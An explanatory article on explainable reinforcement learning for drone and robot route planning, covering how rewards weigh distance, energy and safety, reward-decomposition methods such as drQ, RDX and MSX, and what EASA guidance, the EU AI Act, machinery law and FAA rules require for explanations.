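# Explainable reinforcement learning for route planning by drones and robots

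## How a learned planner chooses a route, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision, the program receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the program to maximize the total reward over time. Engineers use this method to teach drones and ground robots to navigate. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the resulting decisions understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field and finds no consensus on how to classify them.

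Suppose a learned planner sends a delivery drone along the river instead of straight across town. Whoever has to approve the flight, or account for it afterwards, needs to know why. Distance, energy and safety all affected the choice, but the trained program is a large set of learned numbers, with no separate record of how it weighed the three.

### The parts of a learned planner

The state is the situation in which the planner acts, including the drone's position, its battery charge, the wind and the destination. Sensors usually reveal only part of the state, and the planner then works from this partial information, called an observation. An action is something the planner can choose to do next, such as fly to a waypoint or follow a heading at a given speed. The policy is the learned rule that gives the next action in each situation.

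A good policy maximises the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the flight, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay, so how far ahead a planner looks depends partly on the length of a step. Qin, Narayanan and Pournaras (2025) set γ to 0.95 in *Coordinated Multi-Drone Last-mile Delivery*, where simulated drones choose a new service area every half hour, so a reward 90 minutes away keeps 86% of its value. With the same γ in a controller that acts every two seconds, a reward one minute away would keep about a fifth of its value.

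Many learned planners also contain a critic, which is a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking an action in a situation. The usual notation is Q(s, a), and the usual name for the estimate is the Q-value. One standard training method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, "max" selects the best action available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the critic's estimate for a turn towards the river is −9.0. The drone flies the first stretch and receives a reward of −2.0, and the critic's estimate for the best continuation is −8.5. Without discounting, the sum is −10.5, so with α at 0.1 the estimate for the turn moves from −9.0 to −9.15. Over many flights, corrections like this one make the estimates for choices at the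 depot reflect a headwind near the destination.

In an actor-critic planner, a second network, the actor, holds the policy and is trained using the critic's estimates. The actor can then fly the drone without using the critic, so an explanation of a flight based on the critic's estimates may rely on numbers that played no part in choosing the route.

### Whole routes and the next few seconds

A route planner compares whole routes, such as one along a river and another over a ridge. A reactive controller chooses the next few seconds of movement, such as a turn to avoid a crane. Many systems contain both, and often only one of them learns.

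*Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests a simulated delivery system in which trucks carry the drones close to the customers and the wind changes during the flight. The route planner searches a map of waypoints rather than using a learned policy. It estimates the energy that each segment would take in the current wind, adds a penalty for uncertainty about that wind, and discards any segment that would leave the drone without enough charge to get back. A trained neural network handles the local flying and keeps the drone clear of buildings and other drones. An explanation of the drone's route therefore has to come from the search, and an explanation of a sudden swerve from the neural network.

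Qin and colleagues instead use a learned policy to choose which area a drone will serve next, and a conventional optimiser then selects the route. *Navigation in a Three-Dimensional Urban Flow using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tonti and Vinuesa, 2025) uses no route planner. A learned controller steers a simulated drone past two buildings in turbulent wind for at most 100 steps, and the route exists only once the drone has flown it. The controller reached the target on 97.6% of 1,000 random start and goal pairs, compared with 61.3% for a classical method that computed a trajectory once, from a single snapshot of the wind. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controller because the classical method could not replan, but it suggests why engineers accept a policy that they cannot interpret.

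A learned policy is not always in control. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) trained a policy on a real four-legged robot, and a physics-based controller takes over whenever the robot leaves the range of states in which the policy may act alone. Explaining the policy would not explain the movements made under this controller, so the first step is to establish which component produced the behaviour.

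### How distance, energy and safety enter the reward

A factor is a quantity used to judge a route, and a weight is the number that converts one unit of a factor into reward or penalty, so that different factors can be added. Li and colleagues give most of the weights of their learned controller as numbers. The drone loses 0.2 for every time step, which is about two seconds of flight. It gains 20 for coming within 20 metres of its goal and 0.02 for each unit of distance it moves closer. It loses 2 for hitting a building and 400/(d² + 50) per step for being near another drone, where d is the distance between them. A last term subtracts the energy used because of the wind, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the route planner also uses.

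The penalty for colliding with a building equals the penalty for ten time steps, or twenty seconds of flying. A single step spent closer than about 12 units to another drone is penalized more heavily than the collision. A crash that ends the flight also loses the drone the 20 points for arriving, so the total effect of a collision on the score depends on whether the drone can still reach its destination.

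Tonti and Vinuesa's reward adds up seven terms at each step, including progress towards the target, a penalty that grows exponentially as the nearest obstacle approaches, a fixed charge per step, and an energy penalty of 0.2 times the drone's speed relative to the surrounding air. It adds a further reward or penalty at the end if the drone arrives, collides or leaves the permitted area. Neither of these rewards includes the probability of an accident. They represent safety through nearness to objects and collisions in the simulator, so an explanation that mentions "risk" is already an interpretation of those quantities.

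There is also no standard set of reward values. *Modeling of Adaptive UAV Route Control Based on Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Yena and Pohudina, 2026), which uses a small simulated grid, gives 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision, while Li and colleagues give 20 and deduct 2. Qin and colleagues leave collisions out and balance delivery delay against energy with one adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They also pass both quantities through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens large values, so the trade-off between minutes and watt-hours depends on the amounts involved as well as the weight.

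### Three routes for one delivery

We use one invented example throughout, in which a delivery drone can take three routes to the same customer. The Direct route crosses the town. The River route follows the water, away from most people and buildings. The Ridge route is the longest, but a tailwind keeps its energy use down. We measure safety as the expected number of safety events per flight, such as passing too close to a person or a building. A value of 0.10 means one event in ten flights on average.

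The weights are 1 per kilometre, 0.05 per watt-hour and 40 per safety event. One watt-hour therefore counts as much as 50 metres of flight, and a safety event that is certain to happen counts as much as 40 kilometres. The last column adds the three weighted factors in the order distance, energy, safety.

| Route | Distance | Energy | Expected safety events | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.0 km | 80 Wh | 0.10 | 4.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 12.0 |
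| River | 5.0 km | 90 Wh | 0.03 | 5.0 + 4.5 + 1.2 = 10.7 |
| Ridge | 6.5 km | 84 Wh | 0.02 | 6.5 + 4.2 + 0.8 = 11.5 |

The planner takes River, which has the lowest cost, although it is neither the shortest nor the safest of the three routes and uses the most energy. Cost here is reward with the sign reversed, so with no discounting, an exact critic would estimate the three choices at −12.0, −10.7 and −11.5.

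### Why the choice is hard to read

A real learned planner does not produce this table. An ordinary critic gives one number per choice, and −10.7 could stand for many different flights. A route of 3.0 km that uses 94 Wh and carries 0.075 expected safety events also costs exactly 10.7. It has two and a half times River's safety events, and the critic would value the two routes identically. (A designer can train a separate critic for each factor, which keeps the parts apart, but has to arrange for that in advance.)

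The reasons for a choice also depend largely on what comes later in the route. Two of the drone routing methods that Li and colleagues compared show this fairly clearly, because both used the same continually updated energy figures. One always took the next segment that needed the least energy, and the other recomputed the whole remaining path at every waypoint. With a full battery budget, the first completed 7 to 8% of its missions and the second 90 to 92%. Neither router learns, and the tests used replayed wind logs on artificial maps, but a learned planner also has to choose a good first segment mostly on the basis of the segments after it. Qin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their learned policy. A drone that stays in its present area saves energy now, while one that flies on to a busier area may be better placed for the late deliveries of the next half hour. An explanation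 that lists only the energy needed for the next move would make the better decision look like a mistake.

The third difficulty is the neural network itself. Tonti and Vinuesa's controller takes in the drone's position and orientation, the direction and distance of the target, readings from obstacle sensors and a history of the airflow. Because its layers also draw on a memory of earlier steps, identical readings can lead to different turns. No single parameter in such a network stands for energy or safety.

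The reward function is short and written by people, but reading it is no substitute for checking what the network learned, because two policies trained towards the same final reward weights can behave quite differently. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) trained simulated robots towards a reward that combined the task with behavioural terms such as effort and smoothness. Some robots had the full reward from the start, while others learned the task before the behavioural terms were added. On four tasks for a robot arm, with a quarter of the weight on the behavioural terms, the success rate was 62.1% with the full reward from the start and 97.6% with the task learned first. For a mobile robot navigating to a goal, the corresponding rates were 52.4% and 65.8%, averaged over several weightings. The paper also notes that under such mixed rewards a robot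 can do well on energy by standing still.

### Four questions, and what makes an answer good

People ask for an explanation of a route in several senses, and a method that serves one of them may be useless for the rest. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Which factors favoured this route?
2. Why this route and not another?
3. Which inputs triggered a particular manoeuvre?
4. How does the planner behave in general?

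Saulières sorts explanations by their target, which may be a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy. The question about a manoeuvre concerns a single action, and the one about general behaviour concerns the policy. The two questions about a route are harder to classify, because their target depends on the planner. Taking River is one action for a planner that picks whole routes, but for a reactive controller it is the outcome of perhaps hundreds of small actions, none of which was a choice of River.

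An explanation is faithful if it matches what the planner actually computed. It is factually correct if its claims about the route hold when the drone flies the route or a simulator runs it. An explanation can be faithful without being factually correct. Suppose new cranes along the water have raised River's true figure to 0.12 safety events, while the planner still computes with 0.03. "The planner chose River because it predicted 0.03 events and a total cost of 10.7" is faithful, but telling the operator that River carries 0.03 events would be factually incorrect. With the true figure, River's total cost would be 14.3 and it would rank last. An explanation can also be unfaithful even though what it says about the route is true, which is easier to miss. River may indeed avoid the school, but if the planner has no information about schools, "The planner chose River because it avoids the school"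 is not faithful.

An accurate explanation, meaning one that is both faithful and factually correct, may still be inadequate. An explanation is adequate if it lets its user do the job they need it for, such as rejecting a bad route. In the original example, "River costs 10.7 and Direct costs 12.0" is accurate, but it would not help an operator who has just heard that a crowd is gathering on the riverbank, because it leaves out how much of River's advantage depends on the safety estimate. An engineer who only wants to confirm that the planner picks the lowest-cost route could do so with those two numbers and Ridge's cost.

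## What operators and auditors need to know, and what the rules ask

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who needs it and for what. People in four jobs may have to judge the route of a drone or a ground robot, though in a small company one person may do several of these jobs. The times in the table are rough.

| Person | Decision | Time available | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approving a route | Approve it, ask for another or cancel the trip | Minutes | Why this route and not another? |
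| Supervisor of several vehicles | Intervene or leave the vehicle alone | Seconds | Which inputs triggered this manoeuvre? |
| Investigator after an incident | Establish what happened and what should change | Weeks or months | Which factors and inputs led to this behaviour? |
| Developer | Release the planner, restrict it or retrain it | Weeks or months | How does the planner behave in general? |

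### Approving a route before departure

An operator often has information that the planner lacks. In TechTarget's *AI drones undertake high-risk jobs along the supply chain*, Chris Paxton of Royal Mail points out that every delivery address has its own risks, such as a toddler or a dog running around, or an overhanging tree. To use such information, the operator needs the planner's estimate for each factor and some idea of how close the alternatives came to being chosen.

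In our example, River has a cost of 9.5 before the safety term, and Ridge has the next lowest total cost, 11.5. River therefore keeps the lowest total cost until its expected safety events rise above 0.05 per flight. An operator who hears about a crowd on the riverbank can use this threshold by judging whether the crowd could raise River's estimate from 0.03 to more than 0.05.

Not every company plans to keep this step. Beth Flippo, chief executive of the delivery company Dexa, told TechTarget that Dexa's pilots load each mission but eventually will not need to. Nobody would then review individual routes before departure, and the weights and limits that the developers set in advance would have to replace the operator's judgement.

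### Supervising several vehicles in motion

Flippo compares Dexa's pilots to air traffic controllers. They sit behind a screen, and if a drone has a problem they can order it to land, fly to a safe zone or launch its parachute. She doesn't mention a command to change routes, so a comparison of routes would be of little use to a pilot at that moment. The aircraft maker Air also has an operator watching its cargo drone, which flies to its destination and waits for human approval to land. If no approval comes, the software picks a landing spot. Both accounts come from company executives and describe how supervision should work, which may differ from what happens on a busy day.

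Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) give more detail from a simulated search-and-rescue mission in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*. The drones scan the ground in a fixed back-and-forth pattern, and a neural network looks for people in the camera images. When the network detects someone with high confidence, the drone stops and waits for the operator. When the confidence is lower, the operator gets an alert that expires. The same operator also deals with malfunctions and incoming intelligence, and can change each area's search settings or fly a drone by hand.

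An early version of the interface showed the drones' alerts and a software adviser's messages in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to respond to the drones' alerts and often missed the adviser's messages, so the designers put everything into one list and used two colours. An explanation sent as another message would compete for the same attention. Barr and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators worked well with two drones, while even experienced ones struggled with three or more in complex settings. None of this involved a learned route planner, but the limiting factor was the operator's attention, so operators would probably have the same difficulty with one.

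EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, takes a similar view of timing in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It recommends short explanations when time is critical, and accepts that a real-time explanation may then have no benefit. The user should still be able to ask for one later. When a drone swerves, "obstacle on the left, returning to the River route" may be all that a supervisor can use, and a breakdown of River's 10.7 can be given later.

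### Investigating an incident and releasing a planner

An investigator has more time, but the company may have retrained the planner before the investigation starts, and the new version could choose differently from the same inputs. The investigator therefore depends on what somebody chose to record at the time.

A developer cares more about how the planner behaves across thousands of flights, including flights in weather that was rare in its training, than about any one flight. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, show how easily an explanation can suit someone other than its intended reader. They trained a planner to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, and drew bar charts of how sensitive its estimates were to each input during a sample flight. The zone's coordinates mattered most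 as the aircraft passed close to it.

This is useful to a developer who wants to check that the planner responds to the zone, although deciding whether to release it would require many more flights. But the intended users are air traffic controllers. Before accepting a detour, a controller would want to know how much worse the other routes would be, which a bar chart of coordinates does not show.

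### EASA's two kinds of explanation

EASA's concept paper lists four groups who need explanations: the people who develop an AI system, those who approve it, those who use it in operation, and those who analyse afterwards what it did. It divides explainability into two types, not the three that Mehmeti and colleagues describe. "Operational" explainability is for end users such as pilots and controllers. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for the other three groups, because they all want a detailed view of how the system works inside.

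For end users, EASA lists what an explanation might contain:

- the goal of the decision
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the reasoning in this case, for instance the weight given to each factor
- the features of the situation that the system took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, economic needs and risk
- the sources of the data

This is close to the table of distance, energy and safety for our three routes. But EASA gives the list as an example and expects designers to adjust the detail to the user's expertise and workload.

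The need for an explanation also depends on who makes the decision. EASA gives optimised route selection as an example of a system that assists a human, who then needs enough information to judge the proposal. Its example of a more autonomous system is one where a person on the ground manages several drones, and the explanation has to help that person decide when to override. If a flight has no human supervisor, operational explainability is no longer needed, but EASA still expects development and post-ops explainability to be necessary.

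EASA gives little guidance on showing that explanations are accurate. It says that the applicant, meaning the company seeking approval, should ensure that each explanation is valid, but unlike for most of the neighbouring objectives, it suggests no way of meeting this one. It gives designers far more help with making explanations clear and timely.

The concept paper is more specific about records. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs, and to see where its communication with the user broke down. An airborne system should store this on a medium that survives a crash. For the River flight, such a log could hold the wind readings, the battery charge and the chosen headings without any trace of Direct or Ridge. An investigator might recover the comparison by feeding the recorded inputs into the same version of the planner,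 if the company kept a copy. (The section on auditing a route decision sets out a fuller list of records.)

### Where EASA's rulemaking stands

All of this is guidance, and Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Comments closed on 12 August 2026.

EASA aims to turn the guidance into generic rules on AI through a separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742. The terms of reference list makers of unmanned aircraft among those affected. The task first produced a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025 with draft specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the draft gives the industry technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and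 EASA opened it to public comment for three months.

In *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) described its AI work to a conference of aviation authorities in September. Its list of recent deliverables includes the first notice and Proposed Issue 03 but no second notice. A company building a learned drone planner can use these documents to see what EASA is likely to expect, but they are not yet binding.

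### The EU AI Act and drones

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law, but its main requirements apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. AI in a regulated product is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. A planner that keeps a drone away from people might qualify, but software that only decides the order of deliveries probably would not.

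Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The article does not mention rejected options or the value of each factor.
- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.
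- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

An operator who cannot tell why a planner chooses River may struggle to interpret its output correctly, so Articles 13 and 14 give a reason to provide some explanation. Neither article requires the explanation to compare River with Direct and Ridge. Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by certain decisions in fields such as employment and credit. Those decisions would not normally include the route of a delivery drone.

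Articles 12 to 14 of the Act do not apply directly to drones, because aviation law is on the Act's list of product laws exempt from their direct application. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI must take these requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Until such rules are in force, drone makers and operators must follow existing drone law. For flights beyond visual line of sight, Regulation 2019/947 generally requires the operator to assess the risks, obtain an authorisation and keep records of its operations. The regulation does not require an explanation of how software chose a route.

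The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products.

### Ground robots and machinery law

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applied Articles 12 to 14 directly to high-risk AI in machinery, which includes most delivery and warehouse robots. Under the May 2026 political agreement on the Omnibus, the Commission would instead write AI requirements into machinery law, much as in aviation. Manufacturers should start with machinery law and check the consolidated text for the exact scope.

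The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, may come closest to imposing a binding duty to explain a robot's behaviour. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must, where relevant, be designed to communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. They must also record data on safety-related decisions made by their safety software, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year so that authorities can check conformity.

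Autonomous mobile machines also need, where relevant, a function that lets a supervisor see what the machine is doing, receive warnings, and stop it or send it to a safe position.

These duties have limits. A robot could meet the requirement to communicate a planned action by reporting "Turning left to avoid a pallet", without describing the other routes through the warehouse. It is also debatable whether a policy counts as self-evolving if it stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

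### Flights beyond visual line of sight in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most small commercial drones under Part 107. Unless the FAA grants a waiver, someone in the crew must keep the drone in sight, and a pilot may fly only one drone at a time. Before take-off, the pilot must assess the risks to people and property nearby. A pilot who relies on a learned planner still has this duty, so an explanation of the planned route would help, but Part 107 does not require the software to provide one. Companies that deliver other people's goods for payment over longer distances also need an air carrier certificate under Part 135.

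In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 to make flights beyond visual line of sight routine, without a waiver for each operator. The proposal would move much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor largely automated flights. The company would have to keep records and report certain events. The proposal focuses on responsibility and aircraft safety, and does not require companies to explain each route as a condition of flying. The final rule can differ from the proposal, so operators need to check the current federal text.

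### IEEE 7001

The standard that deals most directly with explanation is IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for autonomous systems, with separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings.

On the scale for users, the lower levels cover manuals and training. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. Level 3 would suit a supervisor whose drone has just swerved. The operator who has heard about the crowd on the riverbank needs level 4 to ask what the planner would choose if River carried more risk. A company that buys drones or robots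 can write the level it needs into the purchase contract, which would bind the supplier even where no regulation does.

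## Keeping energy, distance and safety separate inside the planner

Reward decomposition is the usual way to keep River's 5.0 for distance, 4.5 for energy and 1.2 for safety separate inside a planner. The designer splits the reward by factor and trains a critic for each, and the planner adds the critics' estimates to choose an action. Researchers had already split rewards to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned the split into a method of explanation in their 2019 paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

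### One critic for each factor

Suppose the drone flies 500 metres of River, uses 9 Wh and adds 0.003 expected safety events. With the weights from our example, an ordinary planner receives a reward of −1.07. A decomposed planner receives −0.50 for distance, −0.45 for energy and −0.12 for safety, and each number goes to a different critic.

The critic Q_c estimates the future total of one factor c. The planner's overall estimate is the sum:

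Q(s, a) = Q_distance(s, a) + Q_energy(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a)

This holds exactly if the three critics describe the same policy, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. To keep them on the same policy, training first finds a⁺, the action that the whole planner would take in the new situation s′. It then corrects every critic using that one action:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Q_distance(s′, a′) + Q_energy(s′, a′) + Q_safety(s′, a′)

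Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)] for each factor c

Apart from the split, this is ordinary Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues call it drQ, for decomposed reward Q-learning.

The designer can also leave the weights out of the critics and apply them only when adding the critics' estimates together. The estimates are then in kilometres, watt-hours and events, which are easier to show to an operator. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that this lets a designer score the existing policy under any other set of weights. The scores do not show how the planner would behave after retraining with those weights, because the critics still describe the old policy.

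### Why every critic needs the same next action

An earlier scheme, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates each critic with whichever next action is best for its own factor. Just after take-off, when all three routes are still open, the distance and energy critics would each use their value for Direct, 4.0, and the safety critic would use its value for Ridge, 0.8. These add up to 8.8, but the lowest total for any real route is 10.7. Each value is correct for one of the routes, but the drone can't fly both Direct and Ridge on the same trip. With the shared next action, all three critics use their values for River, and the sum is 10.7.

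The error can also ruin the planner's behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the schemes on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and a treasure, where they could calculate the correct value for every critic. The HRA planner got stuck in the cell directly below the treasure, repeatedly moving into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, and the gold critic's estimate still included gold that the planner could have gone back for. The values from HRA's critics stayed far from the correct ones, while those from drQ's critics became almost exactly correct.

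Another scheme, drSARSA, updates all critics with the action the planner takes next during training, including random exploratory actions. The critics then all evaluate the same policy, but it is the exploring policy rather than the one that will fly. This made little difference on the grid. For a drone next to a building, however, the safety critic's estimates might include random turns into the wall that the finished planner would never make.

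Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that drQ's critics converge to the correct value for each factor, provided that training keeps trying every action in every situation and the size of the corrections shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof applies to planners that store their estimates in a table, not to neural networks. Even without that guarantee, trying every action matters for explanation, because a planner that has flown River a thousand times and Direct twice has little data for estimating Direct's energy use, distance and safety.

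### Planners with a separate actor

A controller that sets a continuous heading and speed can't compare every possible action, so it usually has an actor to choose one. MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to such planners with SAC-D, a version of the actor-critic method SAC. Its critic network has one output per factor. Each output learns from its own part of the reward, and the weighted sum of the outputs trains the actor. Every critic update takes its next action from the actor, so all the outputs evaluate the same policy.

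SAC keeps two copies of its critic and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. SAC-D compares the two copies' totals and takes every factor from the copy with the lower total. Taking the lower estimate for each factor separately could combine one copy's distance with the other's safety. SAC also gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions varied. SAC-D's critic has a separate output for this bonus, so a full breakdown of a turn includes the bonus as well as distance, energy and safety.

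Across eight simulated control tasks, a simple version that let each factor choose its own copy of the critic did clearly worse than ordinary SAC. The full version, which uses one choice for all factors and reconciles their conflicting updates, did slightly better than SAC on average but varied more between runs. Splitting the critic therefore doesn't have to make a planner worse if it is done carefully.

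For continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues measure the influence of factor i by removing it from the sum and checking how much the direction of improvement changes:

influence of i = λ ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here ∇ₐ is the slope of the estimate as the action changes, Q₋ᵢ is the sum without factor i, and λ is a fixed step size. A factor can make up much of the total but have almost no influence if its value is about the same whatever the planner does. In a simulated two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward had the most influence for nearly the whole run. The penalty for falling had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when an obstacle blocked its way.

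The actor can choose actions without the critic, so influence describes only what the actor was trained towards. The link between critic and actor is even weaker in methods that train the actor on the rewards it collected instead of on the critic's estimates.

### Splitting the value of a finished policy

A company that doesn't want to retrain a planner it has already tested can keep the policy unchanged and fit factor critics afterwards, using the same update but replacing a⁺ with the action the finished policy takes in s′. The training flights need to include some other routes, or the critics will learn only about the routes the policy usually takes.

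Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use a simulator instead of new critics. The simulator starts from the present situation, takes the action in question and then follows the finished policy, and the program adds up each part of the reward:

Q_c(s, a) = average of (r_c,₀ + γ r_c,₁ + γ² r_c,₂ + …)

This also shows when each penalty is likely to arise, such as whether River's energy use comes early or in the headwind near the end. A language model rewrites the reward function to return its parts separately. Kim and colleagues tested the system on a controller for four connected water tanks, not on a vehicle. Anyone using it for a drone should check on recorded steps that the parts still add up to the original reward, because a term lost in the rewriting would be missing from every explanation.

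The policy never used these figures to choose, so "River gains 2.8 on safety" may be factually correct without being faithful.

### River against Direct, factor by factor

Once the planner has separate estimates, it can compare two actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation, or RDX, as the list of differences between the chosen action a₁ and the foil a₂:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂) for each factor c

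A positive difference favours the chosen action. The table gives the differences for River against each of the other two routes, with no discounting.

| Factor | River against Direct | River against Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Energy | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Safety | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.3 | +0.8 |

The planner ranks River above Direct because River is safer, and above Ridge because River is shorter, even though Ridge is safer. The explanation "The planner chose River for safety" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the route River was compared with.

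With a dozen factors, the full list could be too long to read. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, cuts it down to the gains that are enough to justify the choice and the losses that make those gains necessary. For River against Direct, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add up the losses: 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5.
2. Find the smallest set of gains that exceeds this. Safety alone gives 2.8, so the set contains only safety.
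3. Add up the gains in that set, leaving out the smallest. Only safety is in the set, so the result is 0.
4. Find the smallest set of losses that exceeds the result, taking the larger loss if there is a choice. Distance alone is enough.

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) is "safer, although longer". It omits energy because the gain in safety outweighs the losses in distance and energy combined, and the loss in distance alone is enough to show why that gain was necessary.

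Saulières places reward decomposition among the methods that explain a single action. For a reactive controller, that means one small turn, and the differences may be tiny. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) avoids this by having robots choose among abstract actions, with the low-level motion left out of the explanation. The equivalent for a drone would be to decompose the choice of waypoint or route. (The next section covers how to find whole routes to compare.)

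### Robots and aircraft

Recent work on robots uses parts of this method, though often to improve learning rather than to explain decisions. *GUIDE* (2026), on legged robots that navigate clutter and mazes, trains separate critics for occasional task rewards and frequent progress rewards. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) gives a real robot's critic one output for the task and another for grasping. It follows HRA in splitting the reward and finds the split most useful when each part depends on different state variables. Neither split would separate distance from energy, but the same network design could if the designer grouped the rewards by factor.

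*Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) does aim to explain its robot's behavior. The robot adjusts its reward weights and its balance between safety and efficiency as it moves. When it was about to reach its target but also getting closer to obstacles, the safety value rose to 0.76 and the efficiency value fell to 0.24. The paper compares such values with what people would expect a person to do in the same situation. Agreement with human intuition is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the safety value caused the robot's next move. An operator also can't tell from the values how much energy or distance the robot gave up. Changing the weights along the way also makes it harder to add the critics' values together, since the designer can no longer apply one fixed weight to each critic at the end.

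The reward in Mehmeti and colleagues' air traffic planner would be easy to split. The planner loses 2 points for moving away from the target and 200 for entering the no-fly zone, and gains up to 200 for arriving close to the target. The paper's introduction lists reward decomposition as planned work and its conclusion mentions it, but its results contain only the flight path and the sensitivity charts.

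*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares a simulated jet's chosen actions with the alternatives, using the average total reward over 1,000 episodes. In situations where the jet fired, firing scored higher than the other actions. Because the reward isn't split into separate factors, the comparison shows that an action was better but not why.

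The fullest aviation example is an older study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022), which trained a controller for a simplified simulation of a Cessna Citation 500. The controller had to follow a target pitch angle while keeping passengers comfortable and staying above 1,900 metres. In one test, following the target would have taken the aircraft too low. At 18.6 seconds, the RDX showed that pitch tracking outweighed altitude, and the controller left the elevator where it was. By 20.6 seconds, altitude outweighed tracking, and the aircraft began to pull up. The RDX was also easier to read than the separate estimates, which looked almost the same for all three possible commands.

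Lemos left out the MSX because it shortened little with only three factors. To describe a longer stretch of flight, he counted how often each factor appeared among the decisive gains. Over 25 training runs with each method, the decomposed controller ended with about the same average score as an ordinary one, but training took almost three times as long because each factor had its own network. No pilots evaluated the explanations. (The section on whether explanations are adequate covers user studies, including the 124-person experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019).)

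### Factors that overlap

Distance and energy overlap, because a longer flight usually uses more energy. River loses 1.0 on distance because of its extra kilometre, and part of its 0.5 loss on energy comes from that same kilometre. The sums are still correct, but an operator may mistake the two losses for separate problems. Li and colleagues' reward has less of this overlap, because its energy term counts only the energy use caused by wind.

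The MSX also depends on how finely the designer divides a factor. Suppose River's gain of 2.8 on safety were divided into 1.2 for people, 1.0 for buildings and 0.6 for other drones. No single gain would exceed the losses of 1.5, so the MSX would need both people and buildings. Without buildings, the gain would be 1.2, which only distance and energy together exceed, so the MSX would need both of those losses too. The explanation would grow from two items to four, although the planner's choice and its total would be the same. A designer should therefore choose the factors based on what operators need to tell apart, and keep the list fixed.

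### Shaping rewards

A shaping reward is an extra reward that helps a planner learn, such as a small bonus for each metre closer to the goal, but it can end up dominating the planner's decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land and found that shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the landing pad determined nearly all of its choices. The crash penalty had hardly any effect, even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same task.

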